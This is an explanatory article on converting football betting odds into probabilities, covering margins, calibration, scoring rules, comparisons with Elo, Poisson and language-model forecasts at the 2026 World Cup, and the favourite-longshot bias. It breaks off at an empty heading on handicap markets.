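# Bookmaker odds as probability forecasts of football results, and how margins, fees and account limits distort them

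## Odds, implied probabilities and the bookmaker's margin

Bookmakers are firms that take bets from the public, and odds are the prices of those bets. A bookmaker who offers generous odds on likely results soon loses money, so the odds on a football match (association football throughout) reflect an estimate of how likely each result is. Anyone can convert the odds into a forecast. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) note in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* that statisticians often use such forecasts as the benchmark for their own models. The forecasts also compare well with those people make themselves. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls the first football prediction tournament at the University of York's mathematics department, in 2010. With a few games to go, the head of department was second, having submitted only probabilities inferred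 from bookmakers' odds.

Odds are prices, though, and they include the bookmaker's profit as well as an estimate of probability. Separating the two takes a little arithmetic and one questionable assumption.

### Decimal odds and an example match

The basic bet on a football match has three possible outcomes: a home win, a draw and an away win. Decimal odds are the total paid back per unit staked if the bet wins, including the stake. A winning €10 bet at 5.50 pays back €55, a profit of €45. Fractional odds of a/b, customary in Britain and Ireland, equal decimal odds of 1 + a/b. American odds of +X equal decimal odds of 1 + X/100, and American odds of −Y equal decimal odds of 1 + 100/Y. Decimal odds of 5.50 are therefore equivalent to 9/2 and +450.

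When a strong home side plays a weak visitor, a bookmaker might offer decimal odds of 1.30 on the home win, 5.50 on the draw and 10.00 on the away win. The raw implied probability of each result is one divided by its odds.

| Outcome | Decimal odds | Raw implied probability | Normalised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.30 | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Draw | 5.50 | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| Away win | 10.00 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
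| Sum | | 105.1% | 100% |

Exactly one of the three results must happen, so their true probabilities add up to 100%, but the raw implied probabilities add up to 105.1%. This sum, 1.051, is the booksum, and the excess over 1, here 0.051, is the overround. Dividing each raw implied probability by the booksum gives the normalised probabilities in the last column.

To see what the excess costs, imagine a bettor who wants €1 back whatever happens. It takes 76.9 cents on the home win, 18.2 cents on the draw and 10 cents on the away win, €1.051 in all. The bettor loses 5.1 cents for certain, which is 4.9% of the money staked. This 4.9% is the bookmaker's margin:

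margin = 1 − 1/booksum = 1 − 1/1.051 = 0.049

People often mistake the overround for the margin, and Whelan complains in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker’s Profit Margin* that many online calculators do the same. The error matters little at a booksum of 1.05, but at 1.5 the margin is 33% and these calculators would report 50%.

These terms are not used consistently. Whelan and some other writers use "overround" for the whole booksum. American bettors use different terms, which *The profit-bias identity in sports betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) explains for two-way bets with both sides at −110 (decimal 1.91). The "vig" on such a bet is 4.8%, which matches the overround as defined above, and the "hold" is 4.5%, which matches the margin. Dmochowski adds that in practice people use "vig" for either of these, and also for the extra 10% that a bettor risks to win a given sum. A quoted "5% margin" is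 therefore comparable with another only if both use the same definition.

*Basics of Betting Markets*, a set of lectures at University College Dublin (Whelan, 2026), lists the bookmaker Paddy Power's odds for Tottenham against Aston Villa on January 10, 2026 as 13/8 on Tottenham, 12/5 on the draw and 6/4 on Villa. In decimal form these are 2.625, 3.40 and 2.50. The booksum is 1.075, the margin is 7%, and the normalised probabilities are 35.4%, 27.4% and 37.2%. Villa won 2-1, but a single result is not evidence of whether 37.2% was a good estimate.

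### Expected return and fair odds

A bet at decimal odds D that wins with probability p pays back D with probability p and nothing otherwise. The average payback per unit staked is p × D, and so

expected return = p × D − 1

If the home side in the example match really has a 73.2% chance of winning, a bet on it returns 0.732 × 1.30 − 1, or about −5%, on average. If the true chance is 80%, the same bet returns +4%. The bet breaks even when the true chance p equals 1/D, so the raw implied probability is how often a bettor has to win at those odds to avoid losing money. Fair odds are 1/p, the odds at which a bet neither gains nor loses on average. For a 73.2% chance they are 1.37, and the bookmaker's 1.30 is lower because of the margin.

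Small errors in p matter far more at long odds. An error of one percentage point in p changes the expected return by 1.3 points on the home win and 10 points on the away win. If the visitors' true chance is 10.5% rather than 9.5%, a bet on them gains about 5% on average instead of losing about 5%.

Whelan writes the bookmaker's price as D = (1 − m)/p, where m is the margin built into that particular bet. Nobody observes p or m, and they can't be worked out from a price of 1.30 alone. The usual solution is to assume that m is the same for all three outcomes. Each probability is then (1 − m)/D, and the three must sum to 1, so 1 − m equals one divided by the booksum. Under that assumption, the normalised probabilities are exactly the ones the bookmaker used.

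This assumption is often false. Goto and colleagues point out that it conflicts with the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per unit staked than bets on likely ones. If the true chances in the example match are 75%, 17% and 8%, the same odds still give a calculated margin of 4.9%, but the expected returns are −2.5% on the home win, −6.5% on the draw and −20% on the away win. Someone who stakes the same amount on each outcome loses 9.7% on average, about twice the calculated margin. Hegarty and Whelan show in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* that losses on football and tennis bets exceed the calculated margin in this way. Statisticians have devised better ways of removing the margin, but normalising remains the usual first step and introduces little error for a balanced match.

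### Who quotes the odds

A soft bookmaker charges high margins, markets heavily and restricts customers who are likely to win. A sharp bookmaker charges low margins, relies on high volume, accepts informed bettors and learns from their bets. On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other and the operator charges a commission, typically about 2% of winnings at Betfair.

Booksums can be lower on a betting exchange than at bookmakers. In *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets*, Whelan (2026) compares prices for England against Serbia in November 2025. A few hours before kick-off, Betfair's customers were offering 1.29 on England, 6.2 on the draw and 14.0 on Serbia. These odds implied a margin of 1.6% after commission, compared with 4.7% to 8.5% at the bookmakers. Nearly all of the gap came from the bookmakers' lower odds on the draw and a Serbian win. Their odds on England were about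 the same as the exchange's.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, outcomes given 70% happen 70% of the time, and so on. Few matches get exactly the same probability, so forecasts are grouped to check calibration. For example, one can take all the outcomes given between 20% and 40% and compare their average forecast with the share that happened. *Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football* (Diniz, Izbicki and colleagues, 2017) instead fits a smooth curve to the forecasts and outcomes for 1,710 Brazilian league matches.

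Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (Foulley, 2021) examines 384 group-stage matches in the Champions League, European football's main club competition. There were 167 home wins, 96 draws and 121 away wins. A forecaster who knew those totals beforehand could have given every match a 43.5% chance of a home win, 25.0% of a draw and 31.5% of an away win. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because they would be the same whichever clubs were playing.

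The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to tell matches apart. Foulley measured discrimination in normalised bookmaker odds by comparing the average probability given to a result in matches where it occurred with the average in matches where it did not. For home wins, the averages were 62.7% and 35.0%. For away wins, they were 48.6% and 23.2%. For draws, which are hard for anyone to predict, they were nearly the same, at 23.9% and 21.0%.

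Poor calibration is also easier to correct than an inability to tell likely results from unlikely ones. If a forecaster's 90% predictions consistently come true only 70% of the time, anyone with the record can replace 90% with 70% and get good forecasts. This correction doesn't help with a forecaster who gives every match the same probability, because the record contains no information about which results were more likely.

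### Scoring a forecast

A score combines both qualities in one number. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, averaged over matches. The Brier score takes the difference between each of the three probabilities and the outcome (1 for the actual result, 0 for the other two), squares the differences and adds them up, and is also averaged over matches. Lower is better for both. Both are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

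The table shows how three forecasts of the example match would score under each result. Each cell gives the log loss, then the Brier score. The last column gives the long-run average if the normalised probabilities are the true ones.

| Forecast (home/draw/away) | Home win | Draw | Away win | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised odds (73.2/17.3/9.5) | 0.31 / 0.11 | 1.75 / 1.23 | 2.35 / 1.38 | 0.76 / 0.43 |
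| Champions League averages (43.5/25.0/31.5) | 0.83 / 0.48 | 1.39 / 0.85 | 1.15 / 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.57 |
| Equal thirds | 1.10 / 0.67 | 1.10 / 0.67 | 1.10 / 0.67 | 1.10 / 0.67 |

If the visitors win, the best of the three forecasts gets the worst score, so ranking forecasters requires averaging their scores over many matches.

The two scores can also rank forecasters differently, as they do for two of the six people in MacKay's imagined match, which Brazil win against Ghana. The first person gave 50% to Brazil, 30% to the draw and 20% to Ghana, for a Brier score of 0.38 and a log loss of 0.69. The second gave 55%, 45% and 0%, for 0.41 and 0.60. The second gave Brazil the higher chance, but the Brier score puts the first ahead because it also depends on how a forecaster divided the remaining probability among the results that did not happen. MacKay finds this rather unfair. Log loss depends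 only on the probability given to the actual result, but the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. If Ghana had won, the second person would have received an infinite penalty that no later forecasts could offset.

Researchers disagree about which score suits football. Many prefer the ranked probability score, which treats a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues that taking this ordering into account adds nothing, and found in simulations that the logarithmic score identifies the better forecaster sooner. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), on Italy's Serie A, still uses the ranked probability score as its main measure but also reports the other two scores.

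The Brier score remains popular because it can be split into parts. For a yes-or-no question such as "will the home side win?", the score needs only one squared difference between forecast and outcome. Its average equals an uncertainty term that no forecaster can change, minus a reward for separating likely cases from unlikely ones, plus a penalty for miscalibration. In Foulley's matches, the uncertainty term for home wins is 0.435 × 0.565, or 0.246. The constant forecast scores exactly that because it has no reward or penalty. Bookmaker odds did roughly 30% better than the constant forecast on home wins, but only about 3% better on draws.

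### Calibrated, accurate, beatable

People who ask whether the odds are "right" may be asking whether they are calibrated, whether they are the most accurate forecasts available, or whether a bettor can profit from their mistakes. An answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, in Whelan (2026), *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, the odds forecast European matches far better than Elo ratings, a standard way of rating teams from past results, and public information offers no easy way to profit from them. But the normalised probabilities overstate the chances of outsiders, so they are not perfectly calibrated.

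Bettors may be unable to profit from miscalibrated odds, partly because of the margin. In the example match, the normalised probability of a home win is 73.2%, but a bet at odds of 1.30 makes money on average only if the true probability is above 76.9%. If the true probability were 76%, the forecast would be too low by a sizeable 2.8 percentage points, but backing the home side would still lose money on average.

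A bettor can profit without being a better forecaster than the bookmaker. Hubáček and Šír (2020) give a simple case in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*. An outcome has a true probability of 0.6, but the bookmaker estimates it at 0.5 and offers odds of 2.00, with no margin. The bettor's estimate of 0.9 is three times as far from the truth. But because it is above 0.5, as the true probability is, the bettor backs the outcome and has an expected return of 0.6 × 2.00 − 1, or +20%.

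Accuracy matters again once the bettor decides how much to stake. The Kelly rule, which maximises a bankroll's long-run growth rate, sets the stake on an even-money bet at 2p − 1 of the bankroll, where p is the probability of winning. A bettor who believes p is 0.9 would stake 80% each time. If p is really 0.6, ten such bets with the expected six wins and four losses would leave about 5% of the starting money. Ten equal small stakes would have made a profit of 20% of the total staked, because the bets were good even though the forecast was poor.

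Wunderlich and Memmert's *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?* (2020) reaches the same conclusion from simulations and from data on three sports. A forecasting model can produce positive returns without superior accuracy, either systematically or by luck, so returns are a poor way to judge it.

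## How closely the odds match what happens

Checking calibration takes many matches. Suppose a bookmaker correctly gives each of 100 home sides a 50% chance of winning. The home sides could still easily win 43 or 57 of the matches, because the standard deviation of the number of wins is five. Over 10,000 such matches, the standard deviation of the share won falls from five percentage points to half a point.

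### Closing odds and results in 479,440 matches

In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) compared odds with results in 479,440 matches from 818 leagues and divisions around the world, played from January 2005 to June 2015. They used the closing odds, the last on offer before kick-off, from up to 32 bookmakers. For each possible result quoted by at least three bookmakers, they averaged the odds and divided one by the average. This "consensus probability" is a raw implied probability, so it still contains the margin.

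Next they sorted the consensus probabilities for home wins into bins 1.25 percentage points wide, and did the same for draws and away wins. For every bin with at least 100 matches, they set the average consensus probability against the share of matches that ended that way. The bins fell almost exactly on straight lines of the form

observed frequency = slope × consensus probability + intercept

| Result | Slope | Intercept | R-squared | Frequency on the line at a consensus probability of 30% |
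|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.003 | −0.034 | 0.999 | 26.7% |
| Draw | 1.081 | −0.057 | 0.995 | 26.7% |
| Away win | 1.012 | −0.037 | 0.998 | 26.7% |

A slope of 1 means that when the consensus probability rises by ten points, the result becomes ten points more common. The slopes for home and away wins were very close to 1. For draws, a ten-point rise was associated with a 10.8-point increase in how often matches were drawn, so the odds slightly understated the difference between matches more and less likely to end level.

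The intercepts are negative mainly because of the margin, which lifts the consensus probabilities above the observed frequencies on average. For example, a match might have consensus probabilities of 49%, 30% and 31%, which sum to 110%. The three lines convert these to 45.7%, 26.7% and 27.7%, which sum to about 100%. The draw line's steeper slope offsets its more negative intercept, so the intercept is not evidence that draws were especially overpriced. At a consensus probability of 30%, all three lines give about 26.7%.

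Unlike subtracting a fixed amount, normalising takes fewer points off a small probability than off a large one. In this example, the two methods differ by less than a point at 30% but by almost three points for an away win at 10%. The normalised figure for the away win is too high, which again reflects the favourite-longshot bias.

Kaunitz and colleagues also tested the intercepts on matches they had not used to estimate them. For bets picked at random from 31,074 matches between September 2015 and February 2016, the consensus minus the intercept gave an expected win rate of 37.7%, and the actual rate was 38.4%.

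Odds can be well calibrated across ten years and 818 leagues and still be too high for some matches and too low for others, because the errors cancel out. For a betting strategy, the same study selected 56,435 cases in which one bookmaker's closing odds were far above the average. The consensus minus the intercept predicted that 45.9% of these bets would win, but only 44.4% did, a gap of about seven standard errors. Presumably the bookmaker with the unusual odds was partly right to differ from the average.

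### Why single matches stay unpredictable

R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and it was far below 0.999 when Whelan tested single matches. Whelan scored 151,254 matches played in eleven European countries since 2005 as 1 for a home win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for an away win. Regressing these scores on the normalised probabilities from average odds gave an R-squared of 0.1213, so the probabilities accounted for about 12% of the variation in results.

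A made-up example shows that the two figures are compatible. Suppose the home side has a 30% chance of winning in half of all matches and a 65% chance in the other half, and a forecaster knows which matches are which. Grouping the matches by forecast gives two bins. Home sides win 30% of the matches in one and 65% in the other, apart from sampling error, and R-squared is 1.

Now look at the matches one by one, with a home win as 1 and anything else as 0. The variation in the results has two sources:

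variance of results = variance of the probabilities + average of p × (1 − p)

Home sides win 47.5% of matches, so the variance of the results is 0.475 × 0.525, or 0.249. The probabilities, 30% and 65%, are each 17.5 points from the average, so their variance is 0.175², or 0.031. R-squared, the share of the variance in results that the probabilities explain, is 0.031/0.249, or 0.12. The other 88% is due to chance, and the forecaster cannot reduce it.

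Averaging over thousands of matches removes that chance element, so Kaunitz and colleagues' R-squared measures calibration, while Whelan's depends mostly on how unpredictable football is. Neither figure rules out a better forecast. If someone could split the 65% matches in the example into equal groups with true chances of 80% and 50%, the new forecasts would be just as well calibrated, and R-squared on single matches would rise from 0.12 to 0.17. Finding out whether anyone can do this to bookmakers' odds requires comparing the odds with rival forecasts.

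### Elo ratings and goal models

*Odds-Setters as Forecasters* (Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, 2005) compared bookmakers with statistical models as forecasters of English football. Kaunitz and colleagues cite it in support of the view that average odds are highly accurate.

The rival in Whelan's data is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess in 1960. Every team has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

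expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how strongly the latest result counts. Whelan chose 27 because it predicted the results in this data set best, which gave the ratings some benefit of hindsight. A team rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76. With K at 27, it gains 6.5 points if it wins, drops 7 if it draws and drops 20.5 if it loses.

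Elo ratings predicted results less well than the odds did. R-squared was 0.0911 for the ratings and 0.1213, about a third higher, for the odds. Adding the ratings to the odds raised R-squared by only 0.0003, so the odds already contained almost all the useful information in the ratings. With so many matches, even that gain is statistically significant, but it is too small to be of much use and may only reflect errors introduced by normalising the odds.

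Whelan suggests that the odds do better than Elo because bookmakers take account of injuries and of how particular teams match up, and perhaps also because they use past results better. Elo is a crude summary of those results, since it counts a 1-0 win the same as a 6-0 win. The regression can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Goal models use the scores, and they usually start with the Poisson distribution, which converts an average number of goals into a probability for each possible number. A team that averages 1.6 goals in similar matches has a 20% chance of scoring none, 32% of scoring one and 26% of scoring two. A simple version treats the two teams' goals as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the chance of each score. The probability of a home win is the sum of the probabilities of all the scores in which the home team is ahead.

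Foulley built such a model for the 384 Champions League matches described earlier. Each team's average depended on home advantage and on both teams' Elo ratings. Foulley fitted the model to the three previous seasons before forecasting each new one, so the forecasts did not rely on hindsight.

The Poisson model's forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. For home wins, separating likely wins from unlikely ones lowered the Brier score by 0.064, while miscalibration raised it by only 0.004. The resulting score, 0.185, is 25% better than the constant forecast's. The model improved on the constant forecast by 21% for away wins and 1.4% for draws. The odds' improvement was about five percentage points larger than the model's for home and away wins, and less than two points larger for draws.

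Most of the odds' advantage over the Poisson model came from better ranking of matches by how likely each result was. In random pairs of one home win and one match with another result, the odds gave the home win the higher home-win probability 82.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the model. The figures were 82.0% and 78.9% for away wins, and 62.4% and 62.2% for draws, where the bookmakers had practically no advantage. Recalibrating the model would not close these gaps, because it would leave the ranking of the matches unchanged.

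Both sets of forecasts overestimated the chance of a home win. When the Poisson model gave a home win a 50% chance, Foulley's correction puts the true figure at about 44%. The odds also overestimated home wins, at least for home-win probabilities below 60%, and therefore underestimated draws. The Poisson model was simple, so a better goal model could come closer to the odds, and the five-point gap is only a rough estimate because the sample had just 384 matches.

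### Language models at the 2026 World Cup

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use team news as well as past results. The 2026 World Cup was a convenient test because its results could not have been in their training data. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models' forecasts of all 104 matches. The study varied whether a model could search the web, how long before the match it made its forecast, and whether the prompt asked for a score or for probabilities first.

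An appendix compares the models' forecasts directly with closing odds. For each match, the researchers took the last prices before kick-off from between 15 and 25 bookmakers and normalised each bookmaker's odds separately. They then took the median for each result and rescaled the three medians to sum to 100%. The models had web search and made their forecasts about two hours before kick-off. All forecasts were for the result after 90 minutes plus stoppage time.

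| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Most likely result correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.497 | 0.842 | 63.5% |
| Closing odds | 0.498 | 0.844 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 0.846 | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.506 | 0.859 | 63.5% |
| Average of the seven models | 0.507 | 0.857 | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 | 0.871 | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.518 | 0.875 | 65.9% |
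| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 | 0.888 | 60.1% |

Gemini's lead over the odds is 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.008, so the two are effectively tied. The other six models scored worse than the odds. The last column is a poor guide to quality. Mistral's model picked the right result most often but had the second-worst Brier score, and its 2.4-point difference from the odds amounts to two or three matches.

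Matching the accuracy of the odds is less impressive if a model can look the odds up. In forecasts made a day before the match, the models mentioned markets or odds in their stated reasons 60 percentage points more often with web search than without it. Web search also improved their average Brier score for these forecasts from 0.535 to 0.512. It gave them team news and recent form as well as odds, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

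In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) found an even closer link. They asked four chatbots for forecasts about 24 hours before each match. The chatbots' probabilities for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those from the odds. Claude cited the market in every forecast and Gemini in only 12%, yet Gemini's probabilities were nearly as close to the odds as the others'. Either Gemini used the odds without mentioning them, or the same public information led to similar probabilities.

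Ding and colleagues conclude that no chatbot beat the market, but the results were close. The odds had the better Brier score, at 0.469 against 0.471 for both Claude and Grok, while Grok and Claude were slightly ahead on log loss. In the knockout rounds, three of the four chatbots also had better Brier scores than the odds. Gemini, the best model in the test by Schröder and colleagues, came last here on both scores. Ding and colleagues mostly used opening odds from one bookmaker, which should be easier to beat than the closing odds of two dozen bookmakers.

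The scores in the two studies can't be compared. Both cover the same 104 matches and use the same Brier formula, but the odds scored 0.498 in one and 0.469 in the other. The odds favourite won 66 times in one data set and 71 times in the other, which may mean that the researchers recorded some results differently. Neither paper explains the difference in scores.

*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often forecasters picked the right result. The best of 13 systems, Claude Opus 4.7 with web search, was right 70.7% of the time. A group of football fans got 69.7%, the bookmaker BetVictor 68.3% and the prediction market Polymarket 65.4%. These figures can't be used to rank the forecasters, because the forecasts came at different times and did not all cover the same matches. All three tests also used models current around June and July 2026, so the results don't show how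 later models would do.

A World Cup also has too few matches to test the odds' calibration. In Ding and colleagues' data, favourites given a probability of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those given about 62% won 78% of the time. These gaps of 14 to 16 points are large. If each group held about 35 matches, though, the standard error would be about eight points, and such gaps would be unusual but not extraordinary. The half a million matches in Kaunitz and colleagues' data show no gaps that large.

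### How quickly new information reaches the odds

Bookmakers change their odds between first publishing them and kick-off. Whelan collected the odds of UK-based bookmakers at various times before 1,120 Premier League matches, from the 2022/23 season to 2024/25, and correlated the normalised probabilities with the results. The correlation rose gradually but only slightly up to the last hour. The odds a day or two before the match already contained most of the useful information.

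The language models tested by Schröder and colleagues show much the same pattern. When the models could search the web, their average Brier score improved by 0.005 between the start of a tournament stage and the day before the match, and by another 0.002 by two hours before kick-off. Late news matters in some matches, but it apparently makes little difference to accuracy on average.

Bookmakers have also priced ordinary team news thousands of times. They had much less experience with matches played without spectators, which is how leagues resumed in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic. Home teams normally have an advantage, and the crowd is one likely cause, but nobody knew how much of the advantage would disappear without a crowd.

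Hegarty and Whelan (2022), in *The Wisdom of No Crowds*, studied 4,338 matches in the top divisions of England, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2018/19 to 2020/21, including 1,862 with few or no spectators. To measure what bookmakers expected, the study used Asian handicaps, bets in which the weaker team starts with an imaginary lead. A bet on a home team with a handicap of −1.5 succeeds only if the team wins by at least two goals. Bookmakers choose the handicap to give both sides of the bet about an even chance, so it estimates the goal difference to the nearest quarter of a goal.

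After adjusting for team strength, Hegarty and Whelan estimated that home advantage was worth about a quarter of a goal before the pandemic. Without crowds it fell by 0.128 goals, roughly half, while the betting handicaps implied a fall of 0.153. They found similar agreement using home wins and win probabilities instead of goals.

Hegarty and Whelan repeated the calculation after every 40 matches without crowds, about one weekend's play in the four leagues. In the first 40, the handicaps already implied that home advantage had fallen by about 0.10 goals. Home teams then had a run of bad results. Over the first 80 and the first 120 matches, the fall estimated from results was more than half a goal, which would have made playing at home a clear disadvantage. In Germany, home teams won only 11 of the first 54 matches. The bookmakers hardly reacted, and the fall implied by their handicaps stayed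 between 0.10 and 0.16 goals throughout. The estimate from results gradually came back towards that range.

Other researchers saw mispricing in this period. Hegarty and Whelan cite Winkelmann and colleagues, who found that bookmakers misjudged home advantage in the first German matches, and Meier and colleagues, who found temporary inefficiency in the early matches without crowds. Fischer and Haucap argued that home advantage changed during the period but the odds did not follow. Hegarty and Whelan reply that the early samples were small and the German results very unusual. If home teams had a 38% chance in each match, 54 matches would produce about 20 home wins, give or take four, so 11 would indeed be rare. But rare results are easy to find by looking for the most extreme stretch after the event.

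By the end of the period, Italian results showed almost no fall in home advantage, although bookmakers had reduced it in their odds by about as much as elsewhere. They may have been right to rely on evidence from all four leagues, since 510 Italian matches are too few to establish that Italy was different.

Clubs had occasionally played behind closed doors before the pandemic. *Echoes* (Reade, Schreyer and Singleton, 2020), first written in May 2020, reported that home advantage was smaller on average in those matches and that referees cautioned visiting players less often. Bookmakers setting odds that spring could therefore have had some idea of the direction of the change, but there had been too few such matches to estimate its size well.

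The close averages make the bookmakers' accuracy look more certain than it is. Whelan says in lectures that they "nailed" the size of the change, but the estimate from results has a standard error of 0.05 goals, so a 95% confidence interval for the true fall runs from about 0.03 to 0.23. That range easily includes the bookmakers' 0.153, but it also includes 0.05 and 0.20. A sample of 1,862 matches is too small to show whether the bookmakers had the change almost exactly right or were wrong by a third.

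## Why unlikely results are overpriced

Bookmakers overprice longshots, which are bets at long odds on unlikely results. The odds are too low, so bettors pay too much for the chance of winning. This error is called the favourite-longshot bias, and unlike many errors in bookmakers' odds, it does not cancel out over thousands of matches.

### Losses on favourites and longshots

Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, measured the bias in 84,230 matches from 22 European leagues, played between 2011/12 and 2021/22. They converted the average closing odds into normalised probabilities and used these to sort all 252,690 possible bets into ten equal groups. Bets on the longshots in the lowest group, whose average probability was 14%, lost 17% of the stake on average. Bets on the favourites in the highest group, whose average probability was 63%, lost 2%.

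Most of the difference in payback is among the less likely results. After adjusting for league and season, the average payback rises by about nine points from the least likely tenth of results to the fifth tenth, hardly changes up to the ninth, and rises by about four points in the last. Home teams are more often favourites, but mispriced home advantage doesn't explain the pattern, because bets on away teams paid back about as much as bets on home teams with similar probabilities.

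Hegarty and Whelan used average odds rather than the best available because bookmakers sometimes advertise generous odds to attract customers but accept only small bets at those odds. Such odds are a poor guide to what a bookmaker thinks will happen.

Whelan found the same pattern in a larger set of 453,765 football bets from 2005 to 2025. *Integrity at Stake* (2026) lists four earlier studies that found the bias in European football and others that found the reverse, including one by Dixon and Pope in 2004. Newall and Cortis suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the number of possible outcomes and on how strong the favourite is.

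### The error in normalised probabilities

Normalising assumes that every result in a match carries the same margin. To see what happens when this is false, let p_i be the true probability of result i and m_i the margin in its odds. The decimal odds are then

D_i = (1 − m_i)/p_i

Dividing 1/D_i by the booksum is the same as multiplying it by 1 − m, where m is the margin calculated from the booksum:

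normalised probability = (1 − m)/D_i = p_i × (1 − m)/(1 − m_i)

The estimate is correct only if m_i equals m. It is too high for a result with a margin larger than m and too low for one with a smaller margin.

The calculated margin always lies between the smallest and largest of the three true margins, because the booksum, the sum of p_i/(1 − m_i), is an average of the three values of 1/(1 − m_i), weighted by the true probabilities. If the longshot has the largest margin and the favourite the smallest, normalising overstates the longshot's chance and understates the favourite's. It may overstate or understate the chance of the third result. The calculated margin also understates the average loss across the three bets, because the favourite, which has the smallest margin, gets the most weight.

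In the earlier example with true chances of 75%, 17% and 8%, the margins were 2.5%, 6.5% and 20%, and the calculated margin was 4.9%. The formula gives 8% × 0.951/0.80, or 9.5%, for the away win and 75% × 0.951/0.975, or 73.2%, for the home win. These are the normalised probabilities from the first table.

The formula can also be reversed to estimate roughly how often a group of bets won. The average calculated margin in Hegarty and Whelan's matches was 6.5%, so the estimate is the group's normalised probability multiplied by its average payback and divided by 0.935.

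| Average normalised probability | Average payback per unit staked | Estimated true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.83 | 12% |
| 26% | 0.91 | 25% |
| 48% | 0.94 | 48% |
| 63% | 0.98 | 66% |

The normalised probabilities are nearly right in the middle of the range. In the lowest group, the normalised probability of 14% is less than two percentage points too high, but that error is about an eighth of the true figure, enough to turn bettors' ordinary loss into a severe one.

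### How an Asian handicap bet works

Bookmakers also offer Asian handicap odds on the same matches. An Asian handicap gives the weaker team an imaginary lead, which brings the two sides' chances closer together. The journalist Joseph Saumarez Smith coined the name in 1998, when the bet was almost unknown outside Asia. Sharp bookmakers now take most of their football bets as Asian handicaps, while soft bookmakers dominate betting on home wins, draws and away wins. Soft bookmakers also offer handicaps, but they largely copy the sharp bookmakers' odds and add a bigger margin.

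With a half-goal handicap such as 1.5, one of the two bets always wins. With a handicap of exactly one goal, a one-goal win for the stronger team cancels out the handicap, and everyone gets their stake back. Quarter-goal handicaps split the stake between two bets, so half of a bet at 1.25 goes on a handicap of 1 and half on a handicap of 1.5.

The four handicaps in the table lead to different payouts only if the stronger team wins by exactly one goal. The table shows what a €10 bet at odds of 1.90 pays back in that case.

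| Handicap | Bet on the stronger team | Bet on the weaker team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | €14.50 | €5.00 |
| 1 | €10.00 | €10.00 |
| 1.25 | €5.00 | €14.50 |
| 1.5 | €0 | €19.00 |

If the stronger team wins by more, a bet on it pays back €19 at all four handicaps and a bet on the weaker team pays nothing. If the stronger team draws or loses, it is the other way round.

### Probabilities from handicap odds

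A half-goal handicap has two possible outcomes and two odds, so the odds can be normalised as usual. The other handicaps have three outcomes but only two odds, so the odds alone don't determine the probabilities. Hegarty and Whelan solved this by fixing the probability of the refund outcome at its historical average for each type of handicap.

Take a whole-goal handicap, with odds S on the stronger team and W on the weaker one, and let r be the chance of a refund. If both bets have the same expected payback, then

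P(strong) × S + r = P(weak) × W + r

Since the two probabilities must add up to 1 − r,

P(strong) = (1 − r) × W/(S + W)

In the data, r, the share of bets refunded, was 28.3% for whole-goal handicaps. At odds of 1.80 on the stronger team and 2.00 on the weaker, a bet on the stronger team wins with probability 0.717 × 2.00/3.80, or 37.7%, and a bet on the weaker team wins with probability 34.0%. The expected payback per unit staked is 0.377 × 1.80 + 0.283, or 0.962, so the bookmaker keeps 3.8% of the money staked on average.

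Quarter-goal handicaps need an adjustment because the middle outcome is better for one side. At 1.25, a one-goal win for the stronger team gives its backers half their stake back, while the other side's backers get half a refund and half a win. The equation for equal paybacks then gives

P(strong) = (1 − r/2) × W/(S + W)

With similar odds on both teams, the stronger team's bet must therefore have a much higher chance of winning in full.

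The method would fail if some matches were predictably more likely than others to end in a refund. Hegarty and Whelan tested for this in the 63,468 matches where a refund was possible and found that neither team's odds helped to predict a refund. Their results also held when they used only refund rates from earlier seasons, so the results did not depend on hindsight.

The method's probabilities closely matched the results. For handicaps ending in .25, it gave bets on the stronger team a 42.3% chance of a full win, and 42.2% of them won in full. For bets on the weaker team, the forecast was 28.4% and the actual share was 28.5%. Across all handicap bets, the average loss was 3.6%, as predicted, which was less than half the 7.8% loss on home, draw and away bets.

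### No longshot penalty in the handicap market

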